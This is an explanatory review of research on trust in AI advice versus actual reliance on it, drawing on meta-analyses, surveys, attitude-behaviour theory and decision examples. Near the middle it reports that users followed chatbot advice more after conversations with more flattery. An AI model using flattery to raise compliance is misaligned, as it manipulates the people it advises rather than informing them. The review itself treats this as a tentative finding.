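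Personalisation didn't make people more receptive. On the first day, ratings were 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the group without personalisation. The survey group partly caught up over the following days. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model intrusive if it seems to know too much about them too early. But the memory group's model had no stored information to use on the first day, so this can't explain that group's lower ratings. Both groups' models had instructions on how to personalise, and these may explain the difference.

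This seems to conflict with the British trial, in which personal information raised reported advice-following by four points. But the trial measured what people said they had done two to three weeks later, while the other finding concerns what they intended to do straight after a conversation. Advice that fits someone's circumstances might be easier to carry out, even if it is no more appealing at first. Both effects are modest, and neither suggests that personalisation is the main reason people follow AI advice.

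People's choice of adviser also depends on which part of the advice a developer tailors. Park and colleagues offered people advisers that matched their values in different ways. When participants chose whom to ask about a dilemma, the most popular adviser, chosen 40% of the time, appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Many people apparently wanted to hear a good argument for the other side, which is a reason to consult an AI without planning to follow its advice. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards one that appealed to their values and recommended what those values favoured.

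After the fifth conversation in the Google DeepMind study, participants did a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The researchers led participants to believe that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ideas. The task measured what people did with the AI's suggestions. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. The memory group may have accepted more plausible ones, but that analysis was exploratory and the result could be due to chance.

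The five days may also have affected how people felt about human advisers. Participants in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while in the survey group comfort with friends and experts stayed about the same. By the end, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any of these people. However, because everyone in the study talked to an AI every day, we can't tell how much of the change came from the conversations rather than from answering the same questions again.

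## Do experiments find people more favourable to AI in action than in opinion?

Across hundreds of experiments that compare AI with humans, people on average slightly prefer humans, both in what they say and in what they do. These results don't support the common claim that people criticise AI but favour it in practice. Three large analyses suggest that people are less favourable to AI when they act than when they only give an opinion. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers often count intentions as behaviour and few of the experiments resemble asking a chatbot for advice at home.

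### Three analyses that point the other way

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from 136 studies with more than 119,000 participants. Each study compared people's responses to an AI with their responses to a human doing the same job, such as diagnosing a disease or giving financial advice. The researchers put all the results on one scale, called d:

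d = (average response to the AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much responses vary from person to person. A negative d means that people favoured the human. The average was −0.15, which is small. If responses follow a bell curve, d can be turned into the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human:

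chance that the AI's rating is higher = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(−0.106) ≈ 46%

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With no preference, the chance would be 50%. The results also varied a lot around the average. In a quarter of them, people favoured the human by more than 0.42, and in another quarter they favoured the AI by more than 0.26.

Li and colleagues then separated attitudes, such as how capable or reliable people thought the AI was, from behaviour. For attitudes d was −0.12, and for behaviour it was −0.17. These figures correspond to chances of about 47% and 45%, and the difference between them could easily be random variation. But when the researchers adjusted for 21 other features of the studies, acceptance of AI was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes, a difference too large to put down to random variation.

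The two comparisons probably differ because experiments on behaviour have other features that make people more willing to accept AI. For example, researchers who measure choices may be more likely to pay participants for good ones, and payment raises acceptance. The larger figure applies when such features are equal. But people who act on advice in real life usually have something to gain or lose, so the simple comparison may be closer to the difference between answering a pollster and making a decision.

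*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 442 results from 82,078 people. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) on tasks where it seemed more capable than humans and attention to the individual seemed unnecessary, and preferred humans on all other tasks (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, because they want personal treatment even though AI does at least as well as doctors.

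On tasks where people already favour AI, the preference was stronger in their attitudes than in their behaviour, the opposite of what the common claim predicts. These tasks account for only about a quarter of the results in a supplementary analysis by Qin and colleagues. In their summary, they do not mention such a difference for tasks on which people prefer humans, which would often include health advice. The result therefore provides little evidence about how people behave when they distrust AI.

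*The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, by Jin, Yang and colleagues in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing*, compared people who had to decide whether to follow advice with onlookers who only evaluated it. The deciders generally preferred human advice, while the onlookers had no significant preference. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives the example of health plans. People are more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommends, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

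An onlooker's rating of a health plan doesn't measure trust in AI, though, because she may find the plan sensible and still tell a pollster that she wouldn't trust an AI with her health. In Schneiders and colleagues' experiment on legal advice, people who didn't know the source even preferred ChatGPT's answers to the lawyers'. So the health-plan analysis shows that people can like AI's advice more than they like taking it, but it doesn't compare behaviour with the distrust that surveys measure.

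All three analyses also measure whether people prefer AI or humans, not whether they rely on AI at all. If participants moved 40% of the way towards a human's estimate and 35% towards an AI's, d would be negative even though they relied on the AI almost as much. People who prefer a doctor to a chatbot in both opinion and action may still follow the chatbot when it is the only adviser they have.

### What makes people more willing to accept AI?

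Li and colleagues also estimated how much features of the AI, the task and the experiment affect acceptance. The table lists the features most relevant to advice. Each figure is the change in d when a feature is present and everything else in the researchers' model stays the same.

| Feature | Change in d | Results with this feature |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than humans at the task | +0.48 | 21 |
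| Participants receive extra rewards, for example for accuracy | +0.36 | 72 |
| The AI handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT does | +0.28 | 37 |
| The task involves moral judgement | −0.20 | 76 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.23 | 44 |
| The AI carries out decisions instead of only advising | −0.34 | 153 |
| Each later year of publication | +0.02 | All |

Seeing the AI as more capable than a human has the largest effect, which more than outweighs the average preference for humans, but this estimate is based on only 21 results. The advantage of general-purpose systems is also uncertain, because it is only 0.06 in a simple comparison that ignores the other features.

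People who can earn money by getting the answer right are less reluctant to use AI, which lends some support to the common claim. It suggests that people express some of their reluctance only when nothing depends on it. But a small bonus does not match the stakes of medical or legal advice. A person may gladly use an algorithm to win a few pounds in a guessing game but hesitate to let one choose her treatment.

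The difference between advising and acting matters more for chatbots. In more than half of Li and colleagues' results, the AI carried out the task itself with little or no human intervention. Most people who consult a chatbot keep the final decision, so the average of −0.15 probably overstates their reluctance. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a similar pattern. In their published analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, d is −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, which chance could easily produce. In the Rutgers survey, too, far more Americans would accept AI as an assistant in decisions such as hiring than would let it decide.

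At 0.02 a year, the average preference for humans would take seven or eight years to disappear. Zehnle and colleagues found a faster change, from d = −0.42 in experiments published from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those published since 2020. In the newer experiments, people judged AI's abilities about as favourably as humans' (d = 0.02), but they still felt less positive about AI than about humans (−0.17) and were less inclined to use it (−0.19). A better opinion of what AI can do has apparently not made people as willing to choose AI as a human.

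### Intentions and actual behaviour

Li and colleagues count intentions as behaviour, so they put someone who says she would use an AI financial adviser in the same category as someone who uses one. This matters because people can express the same distrust when stating an intention as when giving an opinion.

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) analysed opinions and actions separately. It pooled 943 results from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human employees. The table converts its correlations approximately to d and includes only responses to the adviser itself, such as satisfaction with it or the decision to choose it, not responses to the company that provides it.

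| What researchers measured | d | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | −0.12 | Li and colleagues |
| Intentions and behaviour together | −0.17 | Li and colleagues |
| Feelings about the AI | −0.31 | Zehnle and colleagues |
| Judgements of its performance or competence | −0.11 | Zehnle and colleagues |
| All results with a behavioural measure | −0.14 | Zehnle and colleagues |
| Evaluations of the adviser | −0.39 | Gelbrich and colleagues |
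| Intentions towards the adviser | −0.44 | Gelbrich and colleagues |
| Behaviour towards the adviser | −0.04 | Gelbrich and colleagues |

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated advisers but choose them, or buy from them, as readily as they do human ones. Their results are the best experimental evidence that people are more favourable to AI in action than in opinion. Even so, people's behaviour is only as favourable to AI as to humans.

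The gap between intentions and behaviour also appears for algorithms alone, where d was about −0.51 for intentions and −0.06 for behaviour, so robots, which people rated as especially cold and unlike humans, don't fully explain it. But the two figures come from different studies, and those that asked about intentions may have involved tasks on which people are warier of AI. A fair test would ask people what they would do and then observe what those same people do.

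The behaviour figure is also imprecise. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.15, which includes Li and colleagues' −0.17, so the two meta-analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Of the 51 results on behaviour towards the adviser, 48 concerned algorithms that give an output on request without holding a conversation, and none concerned chatbots.

In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people also favoured humans less when researchers recorded behaviour (−0.14) than when they didn't (−0.23), though this difference could be due to chance. Zehnle and colleagues classed 131 results as behavioural responses, but only 67 results in the whole dataset came from a behavioural measure. At least 64 of the 131 must therefore have come from another kind of measure, probably of intentions in most cases.

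People may also prefer a human simply because they expect the human to do better. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by including only studies in which the AI and the human performed equally well. It reviewed 162 studies, 146 of which supplied figures for the meta-analysis. People rated the AI partners as less competent and less likeable than the human ones, but behavioural trust, which includes relying on a partner when the outcome is uncertain, did not differ significantly.

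There was strong evidence that people relied equally on AI and human partners, but ambiguous evidence on whether they said they trusted them equally. This suggests a modest gap, with people underrating an AI's competence but relying on it as much as on a human. However, many of the partners were robots or virtual characters, and some of the tasks were economic games, so the result may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her neck.

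### Do these experiments resemble asking a chatbot?

Few of the experiments resembled the situations in which people consult a chatbot. Only 7 of Li and colleagues' 287 results come from real-world settings, and the rest are from hypothetical scenarios. About a fifth of Gelbrich and colleagues' studies were field experiments, but these concern customer service as well as advice.

Most of the AI in these experiments also predates today's chatbots. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2022, and its topics include self-driving cars, automated job interviews and news stories written by computers. Gelbrich and colleagues ended their search in June 2023. Alekseev and Strobel (2026) point out that experiments range from using commercial systems such as ChatGPT to merely labelling something "AI". An experiment that uses only the label can measure what people assume about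 AI, but not how they respond after months of getting useful answers from it.

The human alternative is unrealistic too. In a typical experiment, participants compare an AI with a human who is equally available and costs no more. The woman with the blood test result at nine in the evening doesn't have that choice, because her doctor's office is closed. She can ask a chatbot, ask her sister or wait. She may ask the chatbot even if she would prefer her doctor's advice, so a negative d could measure her preference correctly without predicting what she does.

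People's preferences also depend on who the human is. About 80% of Zehnle and colleagues' results compared AI with a human expert, and in those people preferred the expert on average (d = −0.27). When the human was not an expert, people had no preference (d = 0.01). The experiments therefore give no reason to expect reluctance towards AI in someone whose realistic alternative is a friend or relative.

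Zehnle and colleagues also found that participants favoured humans twice as strongly when each responded to both a human and an AI (−0.38) as when each responded to only one (−0.19). Seeing the two together may draw attention to what the AI lacks. If so, experiments that show both could exaggerate how reluctant people are when they use a chatbot without a human adviser to compare it with. But Li and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of experiment, so the effect is uncertain.

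According to Zehnle and colleagues, the preference for humans shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but their separate comparisons give only mixed support. The preference was smaller when researchers recorded behaviour or rewarded good decisions, but slightly larger in field settings and when participants saw more than plain text. All four differences are small enough to be due to chance. More realistic experiments would probably change the estimates, but the existing ones can't show by how much.

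### Preferring one source and using them all equally

People can state a clear preference for one source of advice and still rely on others just as much. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, asked 216 people in Britain to predict whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match. Each person made 20 predictions of each kind. If a machine-learning model's prediction differed from their first answer, they saw it and could switch. They earned 20p for each correct answer.

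Participants saw 12 facts about each case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and the model used six of them. The researchers told participants that an algorithm, an expert or both together had selected the six. About half the participants chose the method they wanted for each subject, and the rest received one at random. The model gave the same advice whatever the method, so only the description could change how much people relied on it.

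Participants chose the combined method 48% of the time, the expert 32% and the algorithm 20%. But the method did not detectably change how often they followed the advice. Overall, they switched to the model's answer in 45% of disagreements. They would have been right more often if they had always switched, because the model was right in 62% of these cases and their final answers were right in only 47%.

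The result doesn't prove that people relied on all three equally. The odds of switching could plausibly have been anywhere from 14% lower to 87% higher when an expert had supposedly selected the facts than when an algorithm had. All the advice also came from a machine-learning model, so participants were choosing between ways of building an AI, not between an AI and a person. Kornowicz and Thommes cite an earlier experiment by Rabinovitch and colleagues that offered a choice between a human adviser and an algorithm. Participants said they preferred the human but used the advice of both equally.

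A choice between advisers can make a slight preference look large. Someone who thinks an expert is only a little better than an algorithm will pick the expert every time. But once she has the advice, she has to decide whether it is better than her own guess, and a slight preference for its source may hardly affect that. This could explain why people so often choose a human over an AI, yet follow an AI's advice about as much as a human's when they are simply given it.

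People use advice even from sources they have reason to doubt. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments with more than 17,000 participants. On average, people moved their judgments 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. Advisers described unfavourably therefore had only about a third less influence than those described favourably.

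## Does a person's stated trust predict that person's reliance?

People who say they trust AI more tend to rely on it more, but the link is weak, and many people with low trust still rely on AI a lot. Researchers have to measure trust and reliance in the same people to study this link, because national averages don't show whether the people who trust AI more are also the ones who rely on it more.

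### Early doubts about attitudes

Psychologists studied the link between attitudes and behaviour long before chatbots existed. In *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, Armitage and Christian (2003) describe the best-known case, a study Richard LaPiere published in 1934. LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of widespread anti-Chinese feeling, and only one of the 250 establishments they visited refused to serve them. He later wrote to the same places, and 118 of the 128 that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests.

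LaPiere concluded that questionnaires can be a poor guide to behaviour. But he asked in his letter about Chinese people in general, while the staff had met two customers accompanied by an American professor. Someone other than the person who served them may also have answered the letter.

The study also can't show whether hostile owners were more likely to refuse service, because almost every establishment behaved the same way. Similarly, national figures for distrust and use of AI can't show whether people who distrust AI are less likely to use it.

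Later researchers measured the link between attitudes and behaviour with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if people with favourable attitudes are no more likely to act accordingly than anyone else, and 1 if attitude and behaviour rise together perfectly. In 1937, Corey compared attitudes to cheating with an objective measure of cheating and found an r of 0.02. Wicker reviewed 42 studies in 1969 and found that r was generally about 0.15 and rarely above 0.30. He concluded that a weak link, or none, was much more likely than a close one.

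### Matching the question to the behaviour

For their work on automation, Lee and See borrowed Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence from beliefs to behaviour. Ajzen and Fishbein thought that many researchers had mismatched their measures by asking about something broad, such as religion, and then recording something narrow, such as going to church. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) describe attitudes and behaviours by four elements: target, action, context and time. In the research they reviewed, attitudes and behaviours were strongly linked only if they matched on at least the target and the action, which is known as the principle of attitude-behaviour correspondence.

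In a 1979 study that Armitage and Christian cite, women's general attitude to contraception hardly predicted whether they used the pill (r = 0.08), but a more specific attitude predicted it well (r = 0.57).

Many polls about AI do badly by this standard. A question about AI's effect on society over 20 years has a very broad target and a long time frame, and it involves no action by the respondent. It has little in common with typing a blood test result into ChatGPT. A matching question would be how good an idea it would be to consult ChatGPT about a test result this week if the doctor's office were closed.

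The health surveys roughly fit the principle. Trust in AI on health separated users from non-users more sharply in KFF's poll than general feelings about AI did in Pew's June survey, even though the Pew comparison leaves out people with evenly mixed feelings, which should widen its gap. But the two polls defined health use differently.

Later reviews found a stronger link than Wicker's did. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, a 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies, found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, held them steadily and had formed them through direct experience. Opinions of chatbots should therefore predict behaviour better among daily users than among people who have only read about them.

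Kraus also found that correlations tended to be higher in studies that used people's own reports of their behavior. Most surveys about AI use such reports, so they may make trust look like a better predictor of reliance than it is.

A larger meta-analysis, *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), covered 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behavior under average conditions. The correlation was weaker for behaviors that people felt more social pressure to perform or found more difficult. Both can apply to AI. An employee whose job requires AI will use it even if she distrusts it, and someone who likes the idea of chatbots may not know how to use one.

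### Intentions and habits

Intentions usually predict behaviour better than attitudes do. In Fishbein and Ajzen's model, attitudes shape intentions, which in turn shape behaviour. Pressure from people whose opinions matter to a person also shapes that person's intentions. Armitage and Christian cite a 1988 review in which the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53.

Ajzen later expanded the theory to include a person's sense of how easy the behaviour would be. He reasoned that people are more likely to intend something they expect to be easy, and more likely to succeed at it. Across 185 studies, the expanded theory accounted for 39% of the variation in people's intentions. Intention and perceived ease together accounted for 27% of the variation in behaviour.

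Past behaviour also predicts future behaviour. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, argue that people repeat a behaviour out of habit, without much thought, if they have practised it often and the setting stays the same. If the behaviour is new, or the setting is difficult or keeps changing, they have to decide what to do, and past experience affects what they do mainly by helping to shape their intentions.

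On this account, stated trust should predict reliance best among people who are new to chatbots or have an unfamiliar kind of question. Someone who has asked ChatGPT about recipes, rashes and many other things for two years may ask about her blood test without considering whether she trusts the chatbot.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means

A correlation of about 0.4 leaves plenty of room for people who trust AI less than most but rely on it more than most. If trust and reliance both follow a bell curve, and together form what statisticians call a bivariate normal distribution, the share of all people who are below the median on trust and above it on reliance is 1/4 − arcsin(r)/2π. Half of all people are below the median on trust, so dividing by 1/2 gives the share of low trusters who are high reliers:

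share = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.4, the share is 0.5 − 0.131, or about 37%. It would be 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated and zero if they matched perfectly. The table applies the formula to the older findings.

| What predicts behaviour | r | Low scorers with above-median behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude to contraception | 0.08 | 47% | Armitage and Christian |
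| Attitudes, 42 studies up to 1969 | 0.15 | 45% | Armitage and Christian |
| Attitudes, 88 studies | 0.38 | 38% | Kraus |
| Attitudes, 797 studies | 0.41 | 37% | *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* |
| Intentions | 0.53 | 32% | Armitage and Christian |
| Specific attitude to contraception | 0.57 | 31% | Armitage and Christian |

These shares are illustrations, because many behaviours don't follow a bell curve. Taking the pill, for example, is a yes-or-no choice. People below the median also don't necessarily distrust AI, since many of them would still trust it somewhat if most people trusted it.

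With r = 0.4, an adapted version of the formula gives a chance of about 29% that someone who trusts AI less than 90% of people do would still rely on it more than the typical person. The chance would be about 71% for someone who trusts AI more than 90% of people do.

Some of this apparent mismatch comes from imprecise measurement. A respondent may tick 3 instead of 4 because she is tired, and a handful of decisions is a rough guide to how much she relies on AI in general. Psychologists describe the precision of a measure by its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Random errors lower the correlation:

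observed r = true r × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of reliance score)

If the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.6, for example, an observed correlation of 0.4 would imply a true correlation of about 0.58. About 30% of low trusters would then be high reliers.

### Trust and use in surveys

Surveys suggest that trust is at least as closely linked to using AI as attitudes are to behaviour in general. In the NORC survey, about 85% of people with some or a lot of trust in information from AI used AI in their personal lives, compared with about 40% of those with little or no trust. Treating both answers as yes or no gives a correlation of about 0.47, and the same calculation on KFF's figures for physical health gives about 0.5. Reducing a scale to two answers usually lowers a correlation, so the underlying link may be stronger.

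However, these surveys measured trust and use at the same time, so part of the link may come from people who started using AI and then came to trust it. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 3,727 British adults by the pollster Ipsos and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. Among working adults, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it weekly at work. The paper describes trust and use as reinforcing each other, which is plausible, but a single survey can't separate the two effects. A panel study could, by measuring people's trust first and their use some months later.

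### Trust and following in a fact-checking experiment

Surveys mostly measure whether people consult AI, but *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people act on its output. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and a level of certainty. Participants could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. At the end, they rated ten statements about the system, and these ratings were combined into a trust score.

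On average, participants used the AI's verdict in 55% of their decisions (73% when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong). The correlation between trust and how often they used the verdict was 0.425. By the formula above, about 36% of participants with below-median trust would have used the verdict more often than the median participant.

However, the study also reports correlations that contradict this one. One group of participants saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. Within these groups, the reported correlations between trust and following the AI were −0.17, −0.35 and −0.35. Taken literally, the people in each group who trusted the AI more tended to follow it less.

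Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall, but only if the groups differ a lot. For example, one group would need to have both much higher trust and much higher reliance than another. In this experiment, average trust ranged only from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and use of the AI's verdicts from 52% to 58%. The following formula shows how much such differences can contribute:

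overall r = within-group r × √((1 − a)(1 − b)) + between-group r × √(ab)

Here a and b are the shares of variation in trust and in reliance that come from differences between group averages. The study's tests imply that a is at most about 0.01 and b at most about 0.02, so the last term can add only about 0.01. The within-group correlations average −0.29, which would make the overall correlation about −0.27. The overall correlation therefore can't be 0.425, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

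The mistake is probably in the within-group figures. Their average matches the correlation of −0.29 that Warren and colleagues report between trust and how often people used the documents, so they probably describe document use and are mislabeled. The overall correlation also agrees with the regression results published with it. Only checking the original data could settle this.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) is the doctoral thesis of one of the researchers. It reprints the same experiment with the same contradictory figures, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. But it describes the trust scale more usefully, as a measure of "subjective reliance". Four of the scale's ten statements, such as "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims", are about depending or acting on the AI's information. The correlation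 is therefore partly between how much people said they would rely on the system and how much they had just relied on it.

Other features of the experiment could have raised the correlation. Participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so those who had often used the verdicts may have concluded that they must trust the system. The questions also concerned the same AI and the same task as the decisions, and under the correspondence principle such a close match should raise the correlation. A general question about trust in AI would probably predict reliance less well. However, eight decisions are an imprecise measure of reliance, which would have lowered the correlation.

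The experiment also suggests that distrust affects decisions by leading people to check the AI's claims. People with less trust said they used the documents more often, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Sun adds that people relied less on the AI when they used the documents. But checking was unusually easy, because the documents were on the same screen. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, so distrust may have less effect when checking takes more effort.

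### What predicted following in the British trial?

In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, people's intention to follow the advice predicted whether they later reported following it much better than their other opinions of the advice did. Right after the conversation, participants rated how far they intended to follow the advice, how concrete and safe it was, how valuable it was to them and to others, and how much it surprised them. Two to three weeks later, they reported whether they had followed it. When Luettgau and colleagues used the ratings to predict these reports, the coefficient was 0.66 for intention and 0.13 for surprise, and none of the other ratings had a clear effect.

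Two people with the same intention can therefore be equally likely to follow advice, even if only one of them rates it as safe and valuable. The ratings may still matter by shaping people's intentions, as Fishbein and Ajzen's theory would predict.

A strong intention also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the behaviour, because the person may have already planned it before the conversation. People may also want their later answers to match their earlier ones.

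More experienced chatbot users were slightly more likely to report following the advice, with a coefficient of 0.09 and a range of plausible values that started just above zero. Younger people were also somewhat more likely to follow it. So were religious believers, with a larger coefficient of 0.49, though Luettgau and colleagues could not explain why. These estimates come from a different statistical model from the one for the ratings, so their sizes are only roughly comparable with the 0.66 for intention.

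People also reported following the advice more often after conversations with more flattery from the chatbot or more validation-seeking. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear effect of sycophancy as a whole in their main analysis, and saw this pattern only when they later broke sycophancy into parts. The pattern needs further study before it can be considered established.

### Low trust and high reliance in the same person

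A small study seems to contradict the positive correlations. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students while they compared human and AI explanations, some of them wrong, of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but said they avoided asking them and used AI instead. One student who called AI terrible at maths relied on it when stuck at two in the morning.

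Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently. Their interviews with eight students support a narrower conclusion, that a person can rely more on the source they trust less. They compared how each student trusted and used AI and teaching assistants, whereas a correlation would compare different students' trust in AI with their use of it. Even if all eight students use AI more than they ask teaching assistants, those who trust AI most might still use it most. Eight interviews are too few to test this, and the researchers relied on what students said about their habits.

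People's trust in AI can help predict which of them will use it, even if most of them say in a poll that they trust their doctors more than a chatbot but ask the chatbot first.

### Distrust as a reason to stay away

Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots at all. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report the reasons given by the 51% of American adults who never use one. Among these non-users, 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information, and another 30% said this was a minor reason. More people gave lack of interest (60%) or concern about their personal information (54%) as a major reason, and fewer gave not knowing how to use chatbots (29%).

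About 23% of all adults do not use AI and gave distrust of its accuracy as a major reason. The NORC figures suggest that about 21% of adults use AI despite having little or no trust in its information. The surveys asked different questions, but they suggest that roughly as many people avoid AI because of distrust as use it despite distrust.

It is harder to say how many of these non-users would start if they trusted the answers. Gottfried and colleagues asked 2,502 non-users to rate five possible reasons for not using chatbots separately, and the average person rated almost two as major. Someone who distrusts chatbots and has no interest in them might not use even a perfectly accurate one. Two thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to.

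Chat logs and most experiments leave out people who avoid chatbots. Many of the most distrustful people are in this group, so trust varies less among users, which tends to weaken its correlation with reliance. Researchers who study only users could therefore conclude that trust hardly matters, even if it had a large effect on who became a user.

People who call distrust a barrier to using AI may still use it. In the British survey, 38% of adults named lack of trust in AI-generated content as a barrier to using generative AI, ahead of privacy (32%) and ethics (28%). Gilbert and Zandermann call it the biggest single obstacle, but the figure shows only that more people named it than any other barrier. Both users and non-users were asked, and many people who used AI every week shared the concern. Younger people named lack of trust more often than older people, although they were more positive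 about AI overall.

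## Why would someone rely on advice they distrust?

People can have good reasons to rely on advice they distrust. A chatbot's answer may be the best they can get in time, they may plan to check it, or they may distrust the company behind the chatbot but not the answer. Other explanations are less flattering. People may be persuaded by a chatbot's fluency during the conversation, or their survey answers may not match what they think and do.

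### Distrusting one thing and relying on another

Many people who both criticise and use AI distrust AI companies or AI's effect on society, not the answers they use, so they aren't contradicting themselves. This could describe about two thirds of the people in the NORC survey who used AI in their personal lives, since that share had at least some trust in its information.

The remaining third distrusted the information itself, so this explanation works less well for them. But a question about "the information provided by AI" covers many answers, good and bad. A person who thinks half of them are wrong can still believe one that matches what her doctor told her.

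### The privacy paradox

Researchers debated a similar question about privacy long before chatbots. Many people say they care about privacy but give away their personal details for very little, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. In *The Privacy Paradox*, Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007) asked people which details they would give a company. When someone requested those details weeks later, people gave away more than they had said they would. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) describes an experiment in which students gave up their friends' email addresses for free pizza, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

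The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people who say they value privacy don't contradict themselves when they hand over an email address. They are expressing a general attitude when they say it, but handing over the address is a decision about one risk in one situation. They can value privacy highly and still think that this risk is small.

Solove's argument resembles the principle of attitude-behaviour correspondence, and it is an equally good objection to comparing national distrust of AI with national use of chatbots. It is a weaker objection to the 2007 study, in which people said what they would do with particular details and then did something else.

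*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) provides similar evidence about AI. It compares how people said they would do small tasks with how they did them. People used AI more than they had said they would for all four kinds of task. For example, almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out what day comes two days after Monday, but 54% used it for the first and more than 21% for the second.

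These tasks carry no risk, and using AI for them doesn't mean relying on a distrusted source. The result mainly shows that people are poor at predicting when they will use AI. AI use clearly exceeded their predictions for eight of the 12 easy tasks but only three of the 12 difficult ones, so the mismatch may be smaller for questions that people stop to think about.

### The best advice available

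A person can also be right to use advice she distrusts, if better advice would take too much money or time to get. Suppose right advice gains her 100 points, wrong advice loses her 100, and going without advice leaves her at zero. A chatbot is free and right 70% of the time, so using it gains her 40 points on average. A doctor is right 95% of the time, but the money and delay of an appointment subtract 60 points, so seeing the doctor gains her 30 on average.

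value of asking the AI = 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 100 = 40

value of asking the doctor = 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 60 = 30

She should ask the AI, even though she trusts the doctor more and expects the AI to be wrong nearly one time in three. If a pollster called, she could truthfully say she has little trust in AI and a lot of trust in doctors.

Her choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Only the harm from wrong advice varies in the table.

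| Cost of wrong advice | Value of asking the AI | Value of asking the doctor | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30 | AI |
| 140 | 28 | 28 | Either |
| 200 | 10 | 25 | Doctor |
| 300 | −20 | 20 | Doctor |

She should see the doctor if the cost is above 140. If she can't get an appointment, it makes sense to use the AI up to a cost of about 233, because it is still better than no advice. Above that, she would do better with no advice.

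In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, participants were not clearly less likely to follow AI advice as the stakes rose, though one might expect them to be if they reasoned like this. The example suggests a possible reason for this result.

In the table, only the harm from wrong advice increases. In real life, good advice is usually more valuable on serious matters too. Being told correctly that a lump needs urgent treatment helps far more than being told correctly how to treat a blister. If the benefit and the harm grow in proportion, advice that is right 70% of the time is always better than none, and a sensible person would follow it just as often when the stakes are high.

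The stakes should affect whether she sees a doctor, either as well as using the AI or instead of it. When right advice gains her 120 points and wrong advice loses her 120, the AI and the doctor are both worth 48 points. At higher stakes the doctor is better, because the appointment still deducts only 60 points. The trial could not test this, since everyone received a chatbot's advice and nobody had to choose between a chatbot and a doctor. Following the advice could even have meant making an appointment, if the chatbot recommended one.

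Asking a person for help can also be embarrassing. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed feared looking incompetent in front of their teaching assistants. One knew that AI makes mistakes but used it a lot because "I can check it privately without anyone judging me".

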